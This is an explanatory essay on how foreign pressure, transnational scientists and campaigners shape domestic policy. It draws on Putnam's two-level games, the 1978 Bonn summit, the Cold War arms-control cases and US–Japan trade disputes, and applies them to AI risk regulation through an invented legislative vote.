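# How foreign governments, scientists and campaigners influence domestic debates on AI risk

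## What did Putnam mean by reverberation and synergistic linkage?

National governments and, in Europe, the European Union make most of the rules on artificial intelligence (AI), including those meant to keep the most capable systems from causing serious harm. But people outside a country also try to influence its government's decisions. Foreign governments bargain and threaten, scientists sign joint statements, researchers from rival countries meet in private, and campaigners adopt demands from their counterparts abroad. Political scientists studied this kind of influence long before AI, mainly in trade talks, arms control and economic summits.

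A common starting point is *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), in which the American political scientist Robert Putnam described two ways that bargaining abroad can change politics at home. Reverberation occurs when pressure or messages from abroad shift the balance of opinion or power inside a country. Synergistic linkage occurs when an international deal offers people at home something that no domestic bargain could, so that a policy they had blocked now passes. Both ideas depend on his account of how a leader negotiates.

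### A game at two tables

Putnam imagined a national leader sitting at two tables. Foreign leaders sit across the first, and party figures, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit around the second, behind him. Putnam called this a two-level game. Level I is the bargaining at the international table, and Level II is the argument at home over whether to accept the result. The game is difficult because a sensible move at one table may be ruinous at the other. A leader can adjust his rhetoric for each audience, but only so far, because "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator of the 1970s, recalled that he spent as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

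Any deal at Level I needs ratification at Level II. By ratification, Putnam meant any process, formal or informal, by which people at home endorse an agreement or put it into effect. The American Senate ratifies treaties by a two-thirds vote, trade unions can block an austerity programme by withholding their cooperation, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty. The scheme therefore covers one-party states as well as democracies.

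The win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a straight vote for or against. Constituents cannot amend the text, since both sides must ratify the identical agreement and any change reopens the talks. Their only alternative to the proposal is no agreement, so a legislator who would like a better treaty still votes for a mediocre one if she thinks having no treaty is worse. Constituents who would lose little without an agreement are harder to win over, and a country with many of them has a small win-set.

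Agreement is possible only where the win-sets of the two sides overlap. Putnam drew this as a line, with the best outcome for country X at one end and the best for country Y at the other. Each side has a point beyond which its constituents would reject a deal, and any deal between the two points can pass in both countries. Suppose Y's constituents become harder to satisfy, perhaps because the law now requires a larger majority. Y's point moves towards Y's end of the line, the range of possible deals shrinks, and the remaining deals are better for Y. If the point moves too far, the overlap disappears and the talks fail.

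A small win-set is thus both an asset and a danger in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Before the Falklands war, the British or Argentine government rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and Putnam thought war was almost inevitable once it became clear that their win-sets did not overlap. A leader who meant to keep a promise may also break it because he cannot win approval at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection to distinguish it from cheating.

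Putnam used a small voting example to show that division at home can help a government reach agreement abroad, contrary to the conventional view that it needs domestic unity first. In the example, the choices are agreement A, agreement B and no agreement. 45 percent of constituents want A and prefer no agreement to B, another 45 percent want B and prefer no agreement to A, and the last 10 percent prefer B but would accept A over no agreement. Each agreement then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can get either one approved. A foreign partner who insists on A can therefore get it, even though B would have won a purely domestic vote. If instead 90 percent ranked A first, no agreement second and B last, only A could pass.

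### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's main case is the summit that seven industrial democracies held in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978. Western economies were still recovering from the first oil shock, and President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted the United States, West Germany and Japan to stimulate demand and act as "locomotives" for the others. The Germans and the Japanese protested that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. West Germany was open to criticism, however, because Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had assured other leaders in 1977 that its economy would grow by 5 percent that year, and it grew by 2.4 percent, according to Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure*. The United States was open to criticism too, because federal price controls kept domestic oil cheap, imports stayed high, the dollar was falling, and Congress would not pass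 Carter's energy programme.

The G7 declaration (1978) contained a pledge from each government. The German delegation promised to propose to its legislature, by the end of August, extra measures worth up to 1 percent of gross national product (GNP) to strengthen demand. The Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, would aim for real growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's, and would decide in August or September whether that required further steps. Carter promised measures to save about 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1985, and said he was determined that the US oil price would rise to the world level by the end of 1980. Among the smaller pledges, the French government agreed to increase its budget deficit by about 0.5 percent of GNP. Putnam adds that the British and French made concessions in the Tokyo Round of trade talks.

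The leaders at the Bonn summit were still haggling over the wording on the last afternoon. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, an American record from the State Department's files, shows Carter asking Schmidt for the highest figure he would be willing to mention. Schmidt replied that the American delegation itself had wanted the number taken out, and explained that one percent came to 13 billion marks. Fukuda had already accepted an obligation to the other leaders but was bargaining over how it would read in Japan. He was content for them to tell anyone who asked that he meant 7 percent growth, but he refused to have the figure in the text because the Japanese public might feel that the summit had singled Japan out. He eventually accepted Carter's formula of 1.5 points above the previous year's growth, although anyone who knew that growth had been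 5.4 percent could work out the target.

Each of the three main pledges had supporters who had already wanted the policy. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately for more stimulus since early 1978. They had the 1980 election in mind, and the Social Democratic Party and the unions included people who supported them. Their opponents were the Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats (the junior coalition party), business and the banks, especially the leaders of the central bank. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into something he privately favoured.

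In Japan, business interests, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency and some ruling-party politicians wanted expansion, and used American pressure as one of their main arguments against the Ministry of Finance. A disgruntled official of that ministry attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics." An official at the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty.

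Within the White House, Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but his closest political aides did not. Congress had blocked the lifting of oil price controls ("decontrol"), as it had under Presidents Nixon and Ford. While preparing the summit, American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

Putnam concluded that foreign pressure was necessary for these policy changes but not sufficient, because the people who wanted the change in each country had been losing, yet even a balanced and persuasive package would have failed without anyone at home to take up the foreign demand. The evidence that foreign pressure was insufficient is strong, since he could name the domestic allies in all three capitals. It is harder to show that the pressure was necessary, as he admitted, because that depends on what would have happened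 without the summit. Each of the three pledges also has another possible explanation.

In *Memorandum to President Carter*, written just before the summit, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues passed on a telegram from the American embassy in Bonn. The embassy thought that weak economic data for May and a German quarrel over tax cuts had raised the chances of a large stimulus. Carter's advisers also suspected that the package then under discussion in Bonn contained some "water", meaning measures the Germans would have taken anyway. Fukuda's government in Japan had announced its growth target before the leaders met, so it is unclear how much the summit itself added there.

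The American pledge has the most serious rival explanation. Carter (1979), in *Energy Address to the Nation*, announced on 5 April 1979 that price controls on oil would be phased out over 28 months from 1 June. They would therefore end around October 1981, about nine months after the date he had given in Bonn. He told viewers that existing law required the controls to end by September 1981 anyway. He mentioned the upheaval in Iran and the latest rise in oil prices, but not Bonn.

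Putnam's reply rests on testimony from both supporters and opponents of decontrol, who agreed that the Bonn commitment had been central to the administration's internal debate during the winter of 1978–79 and instrumental in the decision. For the American side he drew on Ikenberry's *Market solutions for state problems* (1988). Widmaier (2008), in *Please Better Shut Their Mouths*, also gave Schmidt a key part in urging the Americans towards oil deregulation, alongside pressures from within American society. Carter's televised speech did not mention the pledge, but that proves little, since he had nothing to gain by telling drivers that petrol would cost more because of a promise to the German chancellor. The legal deadline for ending controls does weaken the case. Putnam himself wrote that the changes would "very probably" not have come without the agreement, and certainly not on the same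 scale and in the same time frame. For oil, it seems safest to say that the pledge made it harder for Carter to leave the controls in place until the law ended them.

### Synergistic linkage: oil prices for export jobs

In what Putnam calls synergistic linkage, an international deal wins domestic support for a policy that would otherwise fail. Suppose that a majority of constituents oppose oil price decontrol, but some of them would accept it in return for more jobs in, say, export industries. Domestic bargaining alone cannot provide those jobs, because American exports depend on foreign demand. If the president can persuade foreign governments to stimulate their economies, the jobs become available, and he can present higher oil prices and growing exports as one package that wins over enough opponents for decontrol to pass.

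The members of the swing group dislike higher oil prices as much as before, but they accept them because they prefer the package to no agreement, and only the international deal made that package available. Synergistic linkage means linking issues at Level I in a way that changes what is feasible at Level II without changing anyone's preferences. It differs from ordinary vote-buying with domestic favours, such as the public works projects that Carter's White House offered to wavering senators during the Panama Canal fight, because a president can supply those without a foreign partner. Putnam expected synergistic linkage to become more frequent as economies grew more interdependent, because each government would then control more of what other countries' constituents want.

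American papers from July 1978 describe a nearly textbook case of the trade. Other governments had tied their pledges on growth and trade to American action on oil, and Vance and colleagues told Carter that "this linkage works both ways." Schmidt linked the two for an economic reason. He had said that German expansion made sense only if currency disorders did not cancel its effect, and he expected such disorders if the United States failed to limit its oil imports. Carter's advisers prepared two statements on energy, a stronger one for him to use if Schmidt committed himself to something like 1 percent of GNP and a weaker one if Schmidt promised action without a clear amount. Charles Schultze, Carter's chief economic adviser, judged that restraining oil imports in 1979 would be in the American interest if the United States could get something substantial in return.

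Schultze is a very clear example of a conditional supporter, but he was an official, and Putnam's definition is about constituents who switch sides. Putnam names no bloc of legislators who gave up their opposition to decontrol for the sake of export jobs, and Carter eventually acted by administrative decision, without asking Congress to vote for decontrol. Putnam called this kind of linkage a crucial element of the Bonn accord. The documents support this claim for the bargaining inside the administration, but they provide much less evidence about voters or Congress.

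### Reverberation: cost and persuasion

With reverberation, people at home do change their position, or the losing side gains strength. Putnam used the term for international pressure that tips the domestic balance and so affects the negotiation, perhaps without anyone intending it. Dieter Hiss prepared the summit for Schmidt and believed that stimulus was in Germany's own interest. He later wrote that summits change national policy only so far as they mobilise or change public opinion and the attitudes of political groups. Hiss thought that this is often enough to give "a bare majority" to a strong minority that had been making no progress.

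The idea does not fit easily with standard theories of social choice, which treat each person's preferences as independent of everyone else's. They do not readily explain why a German banker would favour a policy more because an American wants it. Putnam gave two reasons that would apply even to people who care only about their own interests.

One reason is that in an interdependent and often unfriendly world, a country that offends foreigners by refusing them today may suffer for it later, so going along may be prudent. Putnam expected this reason to matter most in countries that depend heavily on others, and to people who are exposed internationally, such as the managers of multinational firms and international banks.

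The other is persuasion. Many international questions are so uncertain that even experts cannot be sure where their interest lies, so a message from abroad can change minds, move the undecided and encourage those in the minority. Putnam quotes a reluctant German who came to support the locomotive plan late, because "in the end, even the Bank for International Settlements" had backed it. The bank's support presumably impressed him because it is an organisation of central bankers known for caution. A German who had favoured the plan from the start welcomed the pressure as a "tailwind."

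Someone who yields to avoid a penalty may go back to the old position once the penalty is unlikely, while someone whose beliefs have changed has no such reason to return. Putnam also counted as persuasion some cases that involved no change of belief. Participants in Western summits often cited the communiqués to domestic audiences to legitimize policies they had long since decided on. One of Schmidt's aides privately described such an argument as "not intellectually valid, but politically useful."

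Governments also try to produce the effect on purpose. Putnam mentions Japanese officials who visit Congress and British diplomats who lobby Irish-American leaders, in each case to loosen the domestic limits on what an American administration can agree to. In 1977 a negotiator for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was demanding austerity from Italy in return for a loan, consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders directly and reworked his proposal to stress long-term investment. The Communists supported the revised version at first. Putnam notes, however, that the economist Luigi Spaventa believed the unions and the Communists had favoured austerity all along and found the IMF's demands useful in handling their own members. As with Schmidt's reluctance, it is hard to tell from outside whether a leader gave in to foreign pressure or welcomed it. Putnam also admitted that his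 model, in which the head of government is the only formal link between the two levels, leaves out direct ties between domestic groups in different countries.

Putnam expected persuasion to succeed more often between countries with close relations, and more often in economic negotiations than in political and military ones. Foreign pressure for a policy can also produce a backlash that makes the policy less likely, which he called negative reverberation. He used cognitive balance theory from psychology to predict when this would happen. The theory holds that people try to keep their view of a message consistent with their view of its source, so a proposal appeals to them less when it comes from someone they dislike. Foreign pressure should therefore tend to backfire when the domestic audience sees its source as an adversary.

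The Bonn papers contain something close to a warning of backlash. Senator Robert Dole had proposed an amendment to strip the president of his power to impose fees on imported oil. Vance and colleagues told Carter that the stronger his statement at the summit, the more likely Dole's amendment was to pass by a large majority. They then wondered, in brackets, whether Congress might react differently if he came home with important pledges on growth and trade. Legislators might accept a commitment as half of a bargain even if it would anger them on its own.

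Putnam thought negative reverberation was probably less common than positive, because foreigners hold back from public pressure when they can see that it will do harm. He had not counted cases, and he conceded that the effect of foreign pressure is hard to predict. The Bonn summit could not settle the question, because it brought together allies to discuss economic policy, where he expected persuasion to work best. Evans, Jacobson and Putnam later applied the two-level game in eleven studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade, and Leonard Schoppa examined American pressure on Japan. Putnam's expectation that persuasion works best among allies discussing economic policy is discouraging for AI on its face, because the United States and China are rivals and much of what they say to each other about AI concerns security.

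### An invented vote on AI limits

In an invented example, a legislature of 100 members is considering limits on the most capable AI systems while a rival country develops similar ones. Forty members want limits whatever the rival does. Thirty-five want them only if the rival accepts the same limits, because they fear falling behind. The other 25 oppose limits either way.

| Members | Limits at home only | Limits that bind the rival too |
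|---|---|---|
| 40 who want limits in any case | Yes | Yes |
| 35 who want them only if the rival accepts them | No | Yes |
| 25 who never want them | No | No |
| Result | Fails, 40 to 60 | Passes, 75 to 25 |

The reciprocal deal passes without any member changing their opinion. The 35 conditional members switch from no to yes only because the rival is now offering its consent. Someone who looked only at the two votes might credit a speech or a scientific report with persuading them.

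Reverberation would instead have to change minds. Supporters need 51 votes to pass limits at home without the rival, so messages from abroad would have to win over at least 11 of the 60 opponents. Foreign scientists might do this by convincing some of the 35 that the systems are dangerous whoever builds them. Reverberation can also be negative. If the rival's public demands irritated 25 of the 75 supporters enough to turn them against the reciprocal deal, it would drop to 50 votes and fail. Under a two-thirds rule, losing nine would be enough to defeat it. Since the 35 support the deal only because it binds the rival, doubts about whether the rival's leader could deliver would also lose votes, even if nobody was irritated.

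The example stretches Putnam's term in one respect. He defined it as linkage between issues, as when a government gives way on oil prices in return for faster growth in its export markets. Reciprocal restraint on AI involves only one issue, on which each side gives the other the same thing. The broader reading is justified because in both cases a deal abroad creates an option that no domestic vote could create, without changing anyone's preferences. The example would fit the strict definition if the rival offered something unrelated, such as lower tariffs, for which some of the 60 opponents would accept limits on AI.

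If a country's preferences were settled before talks began, an analyst could work out the result of the domestic contest first and then feed it into a model of the international one. Putnam cites a study of the negotiations between Britain and China over Hong Kong that took this approach, but he argued that reverberation and synergistic linkage both rule it out. With reverberation, the talks change what individuals want or how much weight they carry. With synergistic linkage, individuals want the same things as before, but the national position depends on which options are available, and the talks have added one. An analyst who polled the invented legislature before the negotiations would have correctly recorded a 60 to 40 majority against AI limits, but would have been wrong to forecast from this that the country would reject a deal.

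## Who besides governments carries influence across borders?

Putnam's model leaves out alliances between domestic groups in different countries, which he called "a considerable simplification". He expected the omission to mislead most on issues with little political visibility and in talks between governments that negotiate often. In the European Community, for example, farm spokesmen from different countries dealt directly with one another. In talks over mining concessions in poorer countries, the home and host governments might each privately consult the same multinational company.

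An alliance of this kind does not require contact. A negotiator may have "silent allies at his opponent's domestic table", as the Americans did at Bonn. People or groups in several countries who press their own governments for compatible policies form a transnational coalition, even if they have never met. Coalitions without contact are hard to study because their members leave no letters or minutes.

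### Contacts below the summit

In *Beyond two-level games*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1993) tried to add the missing contacts to the model. He studied the long negotiation over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the land-based missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at targets in and around Europe. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe and, at the same time, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. NATO made the offer because European publics would never have accepted the missiles alone, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). The talks eventually led to the treaty of December 1987, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016).

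One of the three kinds of contact Knopf distinguished is transgovernmental, in which officials of one government work with officials of another. He included cases where a united government sides with one faction of a divided one. In 1979 Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, promoted the "zero option", under which NATO would deploy no new missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Ronald Reagan later made it the American position, as Thomas Risse recounts in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017).

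Transnational contact links private groups in different countries. The West German Social Democrats and the British and Dutch Labour parties were out of office for most of the 1980s, but they shared a forum in the Socialist International, and their security specialists developed similar proposals.

Knopf coined the term "cross-level contact" for dealings between the people of one country and the government of another. In his account, European protesters strengthened some factions in the Reagan administration's internal debates over what to offer Moscow. Soviet leaders, in turn, tried to sway voters in the countries due to receive NATO missiles, each of which faced an election before the missiles arrived. Moscow hoped these voters would break NATO's unity, but the first missiles arrived on schedule in 1983.

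Knopf also added a third level to Putnam's two, for alliances, since Washington had to bargain with its allies as well as with its adversary. Another scholar, Kjell Goldmann, thought that the European demonstrators had influenced Washington indirectly, through pressure from their own governments. Knopf agreed, but argued that the protests also had a direct effect there. He had interviewed 23 American officials about domestic influences on arms control, and 17 of them brought up the INF talks or European pressure without being asked. That is good evidence that officials noticed the pressure, but weaker evidence of which decisions would have been different without it.

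The quality of the American offer is also in doubt. The Foreign Service Journal compared the zero option to offering a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds, because NATO had nothing deployed to trade. Protest therefore helped to produce a proposal that Moscow seemed certain to refuse, and the proposal became a treaty only because Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted it. Knopf concluded in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protest movements can put arms control on a government's agenda, or raise one proposal above others, but have little influence on the details once serious talks begin. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze never won a freeze, but it pushed the Reagan administration into talks earlier than the administration had intended.

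### Experts, activists and patrons

Knopf's categories describe who is in contact with whom, but not why anyone listens. In the *Introduction* to a book on international institutions and domestic politics, Daniel Drezner complained that Putnam had left both reverberation and synergistic linkage "underspecified", and asked how exactly outsiders change the minds of people at home. Other scholars have described at least three ways this might happen.

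Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a collection of case studies, argued that officials who do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want turn to epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members may come from different disciplines, but they must share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

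Haas illustrates the uncertainty with the ozone layer, which is invisible and lies between seven and fifteen miles up. Ministers cannot judge a threat to it by political instinct, and raw measurements would not help them much. They need experts to explain how the process works and what would follow from each choice, and that explanation shapes what they take their country's interest to be. As ministries and international secretariats give the experts posts and responsibilities, the experts' view becomes part of the routine and may outlast the circumstances that first made it attractive. Governments that listen to the same expert community also tend to adopt similar policies, even if none of them has pressured another.

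Haas concluded that experts influence the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power between states still largely determines how far governments follow their advice. In the same collection, G. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War found that experts could agree only on matters far from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, proposed that more cohesive communities have more influence. AI researchers as a whole are a doubtful case under both Haas's definition and Cross's hypothesis, because they disagree about how an advanced system might become dangerous and about what would count as evidence. Smaller groups among them may qualify.

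Activists, by contrast, often face a government that understands their demands and refuses them. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how blocked activists ask international campaign groups for help, and those groups persuade foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on the government at home. They called this the boomerang pattern, because the demand leaves the country and comes back with more force. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the steps. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the reverse, in which international organisations that have met an obstacle abroad start a campaign and then recruit local partners, which makes it less clear whom the campaign represents.

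The pressure that comes back may change a government's behaviour without changing anyone's mind. In a chapter written with Sikkink, Risse found that repressive governments usually begin with tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners or signing an agreement, to recover foreign aid or weaken the opposition. In Kenya in the early 1990s, repression resumed when the pressure eased. Still, once a government has publicly endorsed human rights, its opponents can quote its words against it. In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos accepted some human rights norms for convenience, but lasting change depended on replacing him with Corazon Aquino, who took them seriously.

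Risse, who earlier published as Risse-Kappen, argued in a 1994 article, *Ideas Do Not Float Freely*, that foreigners with an idea need a way into a country's political system and a partner inside it who can build a winning coalition. His main example was common security, the doctrine that neither side in a nuclear rivalry can be secure unless the other is too. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought the doctrine to an international commission led by Olof Palme, the former Swedish prime minister. The Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, the head of a Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada. The commission reported in 1982, with no visible effect on Soviet policy. In February 1986 Gorbachev, whom Arbatov was by then advising, told a party congress that security between the United States and the Soviet Union "can only be mutual".

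Gorbachev described his views as "close or identical" to those of European Social Democrats such as Bahr. Risse admitted that the compliment might have been self-serving, and that nobody can tell how far the ideas persuaded Gorbachev and how far they helped him justify what he was already inclined to do. Some of the new thinking also came from Russia. Jeff Checkel traced Gorbachev's less hostile picture of capitalism to scholars at another Moscow institute. Risse accepted this and claimed a foreign origin mainly for the specific military ideas.

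### Scientists and the limits on missile defence

In the early 1960s, American arms control specialists argued that defenses against nuclear missiles were dangerous. A country that thought it could stop a retaliation weakened by its own first strike might be tempted to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made this case to Soviet scientists in early 1964 at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957. Meetings like this, where non-officials from different countries discuss state policy, are called Track 2 dialogues.

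The argument took years to gain acceptance. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary pressed it on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he thought defensive weapons saved lives. But in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

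Emanuel Adler's study of this case in Haas's collection traced the idea to an American epistemic community, whose theories were unusually influential because nobody had experienced a war between nuclear powers. In Haas's summary, the experts framed the issue before governments debated it, which favoured their preferred outcome in the later negotiations.

The main authority on the Soviet side is Matthew Evangelista, author of *The paradox of state strength* (1995), who interviewed Ruina and other Western participants and later worked in the Communist Party's archives. The files show that the Soviet scientists did not act independently. In January 1960 the Pugwash organiser Joseph Rotblat proposed a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official nuclear test ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to submit the invitation to the party's Central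 Committee, whose Secretariat considered it that February. This control makes it harder to see the contacts as private friendships between scientists, but it also meant that what the scientists heard abroad could reach the leadership. Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, concludes that such contacts "at times" played a crucial role because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

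The rival account is that cost and strategy would have produced the treaty even if the scientists had never met. By the late 1960s engineers could put several warheads on one missile, which made it cheaper to overwhelm a defence than to build one. The Soviet system around Moscow had serious technical problems, and in 1969 the American programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. The timing also fits this account. Kosygin was still rejecting the scientists' argument three years after they had made it, and Moscow agreed to negotiate in June 1968, within days of a Senate vote to fund the American system. Fear of losing a race in defensive technology would explain that decision well enough.

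The strategic part of the explanation depends more on the scientists than it appears to. A leader has to accept a theory of deterrence to see his own undefended cities as a source of safety, and the experts supplied that theory. But a Soviet leader could have signed simply to stop the American programme, without accepting any theory about his own. The evidence that the scientists had influence is therefore stronger for how the two governments came to describe the problem than for why they settled it when they did. Haas had drawn the line between experts and power in roughly the same place.

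The shared vocabulary did not constrain anyone for long either. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) shows that the Reagan administration used the language of strategic stability to seek an advantage. The administration described its own new weapons and planned missile defence as stabilising, played down the dangers of both, and called the large Soviet missiles destabilising.

### Seismometers at the test sites

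The second case is better documented. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration objected that nobody could verify a ban, but nearby seismic stations can detect much smaller underground explosions than distant stations can.

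Risse judges that the stations publicly showed a complete test ban could be verified, which discredited a major American objection. That slightly overstates the case, because instruments beside a known test site cannot rule out a secret test elsewhere in a very large country. The stations did prove that Moscow would let foreigners take ground measurements next to one of its most secret sites.

The scientists quickly found support in Congress. In autumn 1986 the House of Representatives passed an amendment calling for a one-year halt to American tests. The administration, the Republicans and some leading Democrats, including Senator Sam Nunn, then defeated it. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet pause ended in 1987.

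The results in Moscow were more substantial. The stations cannot have caused the moratorium, which was already in force when the Americans arrived with their equipment, but the Soviet position on secrecy and inspection changed afterwards. Evangelista credits a transnational community of disarmament supporters with "considerable success" in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. Part of his evidence is a 1992 interview with Evgenii Velikhov, the physicist who was the Americans' chief partner at the Academy. Velikhov was in a position to know, but participants in such projects have good reason to remember them as important.

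Some explanations of the Soviet change of course also leave scientists out. Kenneth Oye, whom Risse discusses at length, argued that the long decline of the Soviet economy made the arms race unaffordable, while nuclear deterrence ruled out a military gamble as a way out. Others credited Reagan's military build-up. Risse replied that Gorbachev's two predecessors had faced much the same economy and build-up, but had walked out of the arms talks and deployed more missiles. He added that China's leaders, in similar difficulties, had reformed the economy but kept the political system. In his view, economic decline made some change of course likely but did not determine which one.

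Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) thought that the comparison between these accounts had been unfair. They wrote that scholars had produced dozens of elaborate models of how ideas influenced Moscow, but only a few bare sketches of its economic constraints. Their complaint is reasonable, because an explanation that few people have worked out in detail will seem to leave a lot unexplained. Still, it is difficult to see how a shrinking budget could explain why an American environmental group had instruments in Kazakhstan. Economic pressure may well have caused the Soviet Union to retreat, and the scientists influenced some of the forms the retreat took.

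### Hard to enter, quick to act

The same ideas reached several countries in the 1980s, with very different results. Risse attributed the difference to each country's domestic structure, by which he meant its political institutions, its social organisations, the links between the two, and the values most people take for granted. He traced the idea of common security through three countries.

| Country | How foreign ideas get in | What became of common security |
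|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Few openings, and the top leaders control them | No effect under Brezhnev, then official policy within four years of the Palme report |
| United States | Many openings, but coalitions keep shifting | A minority position throughout |
| West Germany | Through parties and large associations, by slow compromise | A broad consensus after about ten years |

In a centralised state, foreigners gain little by winning over the public or a few officials, because only the top leaders can change policy. Once a leader is persuaded, however, few people can stop him. In an open state like the US, almost anyone can get a hearing, but a proposal must then survive Congress, the agencies and the next election.

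Senator Sam Nunn's record illustrates the American half of the argument. When the Reagan administration's plans for missile defence threatened the ABM Treaty, he joined the arms controllers and the European allies in defending it, and the treaty survived. On nuclear testing he opposed the arms controllers, and they lost. They had good access to Congress in both disputes, but only in the first was a senator with enough votes behind him on their side.

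Evangelista tested the Soviet half by following one country through a change of system. After 1989 Soviet politics opened up, and transnational campaigners could promote their policies more freely but became less effective at getting them carried out, which is the paradox in his title. This comparison is more convincing than one between Moscow and Washington, because history and culture stay the same. It is still imperfect, because the Soviet state was falling apart in those years and would have struggled to carry out anyone's policies.

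Another problem is that the argument can explain almost any result in a centralised state if the leader's receptiveness is inferred from whether foreign ideas had an effect. To avoid this circularity, one needs evidence of the leader's inclinations from before the foreigners arrived. Risse had some evidence that Gorbachev came to power with clear ideas about domestic reform but few fixed convictions about foreign policy, so he had room to learn. But if so much depends on a receptive leader, the foreigners deserve less of the credit, and his successor can undo the result just as quickly.

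Applied to AI, the argument predicts that foreign scientists will struggle to reach China's leaders but could see fast results if they succeed. In Washington, it predicts that they will get meetings easily but rarely get laws passed. The European Union probably resembles West Germany more than it resembles China or the United States, because its compromises involve many parties.

### Who plays these roles on AI

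- Scientists who write joint assessments for many governments at once, such as the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*, come closest to the advisers that Haas described.
- Researchers from rival countries meet in Track 2 dialogues, among them the International Dialogues on AI Safety, much as physicists did at Pugwash.
- Campaign groups with branches in several countries, such as PauseAI, can use a foreign law or statement as an argument at home.
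- Staff of government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, compare methods with their counterparts abroad, which is transgovernmental contact in Knopf's sense.
- AI companies lobby in several capitals at the same time, like the mining firms in Putnam's example.
- International organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, can offer domestic groups expertise and a source of legitimacy, two of the roles on Drezner's list.
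- Legislators, ministers and leaders' personal advisers can act as the domestic patrons whom all the others need.

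## When does foreign pressure work, and how can anyone tell?

Researchers can fairly easily list the people who carry ideas about AI across borders, but it is much harder to show that those people changed what a government did. Governments constantly hear demands from abroad and revise their policies for many other reasons. Political scientists have tried to isolate foreign influence in two ways. Some compare disputes in which one government pressed another on several subjects at once and got different results. Others run survey experiments that randomly assign which participants hear a message from a foreign source.

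### Five disputes with Japan

The Japanese word *gaiatsu* means foreign pressure, and it often stands for the belief that Japan changes course only when foreigners force it to. Nadeau (2018), in *The End of Gaiatsu?*, says this doesn't fully explain even the most famous case, Japan's opening to the world in the 1850s. American warships may have prompted it, but Japanese leaders had also seen what foreigners were doing in China and were determined to avoid the same fate.

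A trade dispute from the late 1980s provides a better test. A 1988 American law required the president's trade negotiators to name countries that traded unfairly and to demand reforms under threat of sanctions. George H. W. Bush's administration named Japan in May 1989 but cited only three industries, to limit the damage. It moved its wider complaints about the Japanese economy into milder talks, the Structural Impediments Initiative, which produced a joint report in June 1990.

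In *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes*, Schoppa (1993) compared five disputes within these talks. In all five, the same two governments were bargaining at the same time, with the same trade law in the background, so the overall balance of power between them cannot explain why the results differed.

| What the Americans wanted | What Japan did |
|---|---|
| More public investment | Promised 430 trillion yen over ten years, roughly 9 percent of expected GNP |
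| Fewer restrictions on large shops | Limited local governments' power to block them and took decisions away from informal local councils |
| Tax and lease rules that would free land for building | Passed the changes, and added a national landholding tax that it had not promised |
| Stricter enforcement of competition law | Made vague promises |
| Looser ties within corporate groups (*keiretsu*) | Changed little |

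In his later book *Bargaining with Japan*, Schoppa followed the disputes into the Clinton years and asked why neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration could compel Japan to end its anti-competitive practices.

Schoppa thought that Putnam's two mechanisms did not fully explain this pattern, and he added two strategies. One is participation expansion, in which a foreign negotiator brings new people into a decision that a small privileged group used to make. The dispute over large shops is an example. Under the existing law, small shopkeepers could delay a competitor's opening, and a wait of seven or eight years was not unusual. Openings of large stores fell from 1,605 in fiscal year 1979 to 499 in 1985. The trade ministry had long wanted looser rules, but the shopkeepers had too much political power.

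The American negotiators set out to change who took part in the talks. Linn Williams, one of their leaders, recalled making sure that Japan's delegation included the Economic Planning Agency and the Fair Trade Commission, which both seemed sympathetic. The Americans gave the planning agency's counterpart in Washington equal rank in their own delegation so that the agency would get an equal place in Japan's. They also held press conferences after each round of talks and presented themselves as champions of the Japanese consumer.

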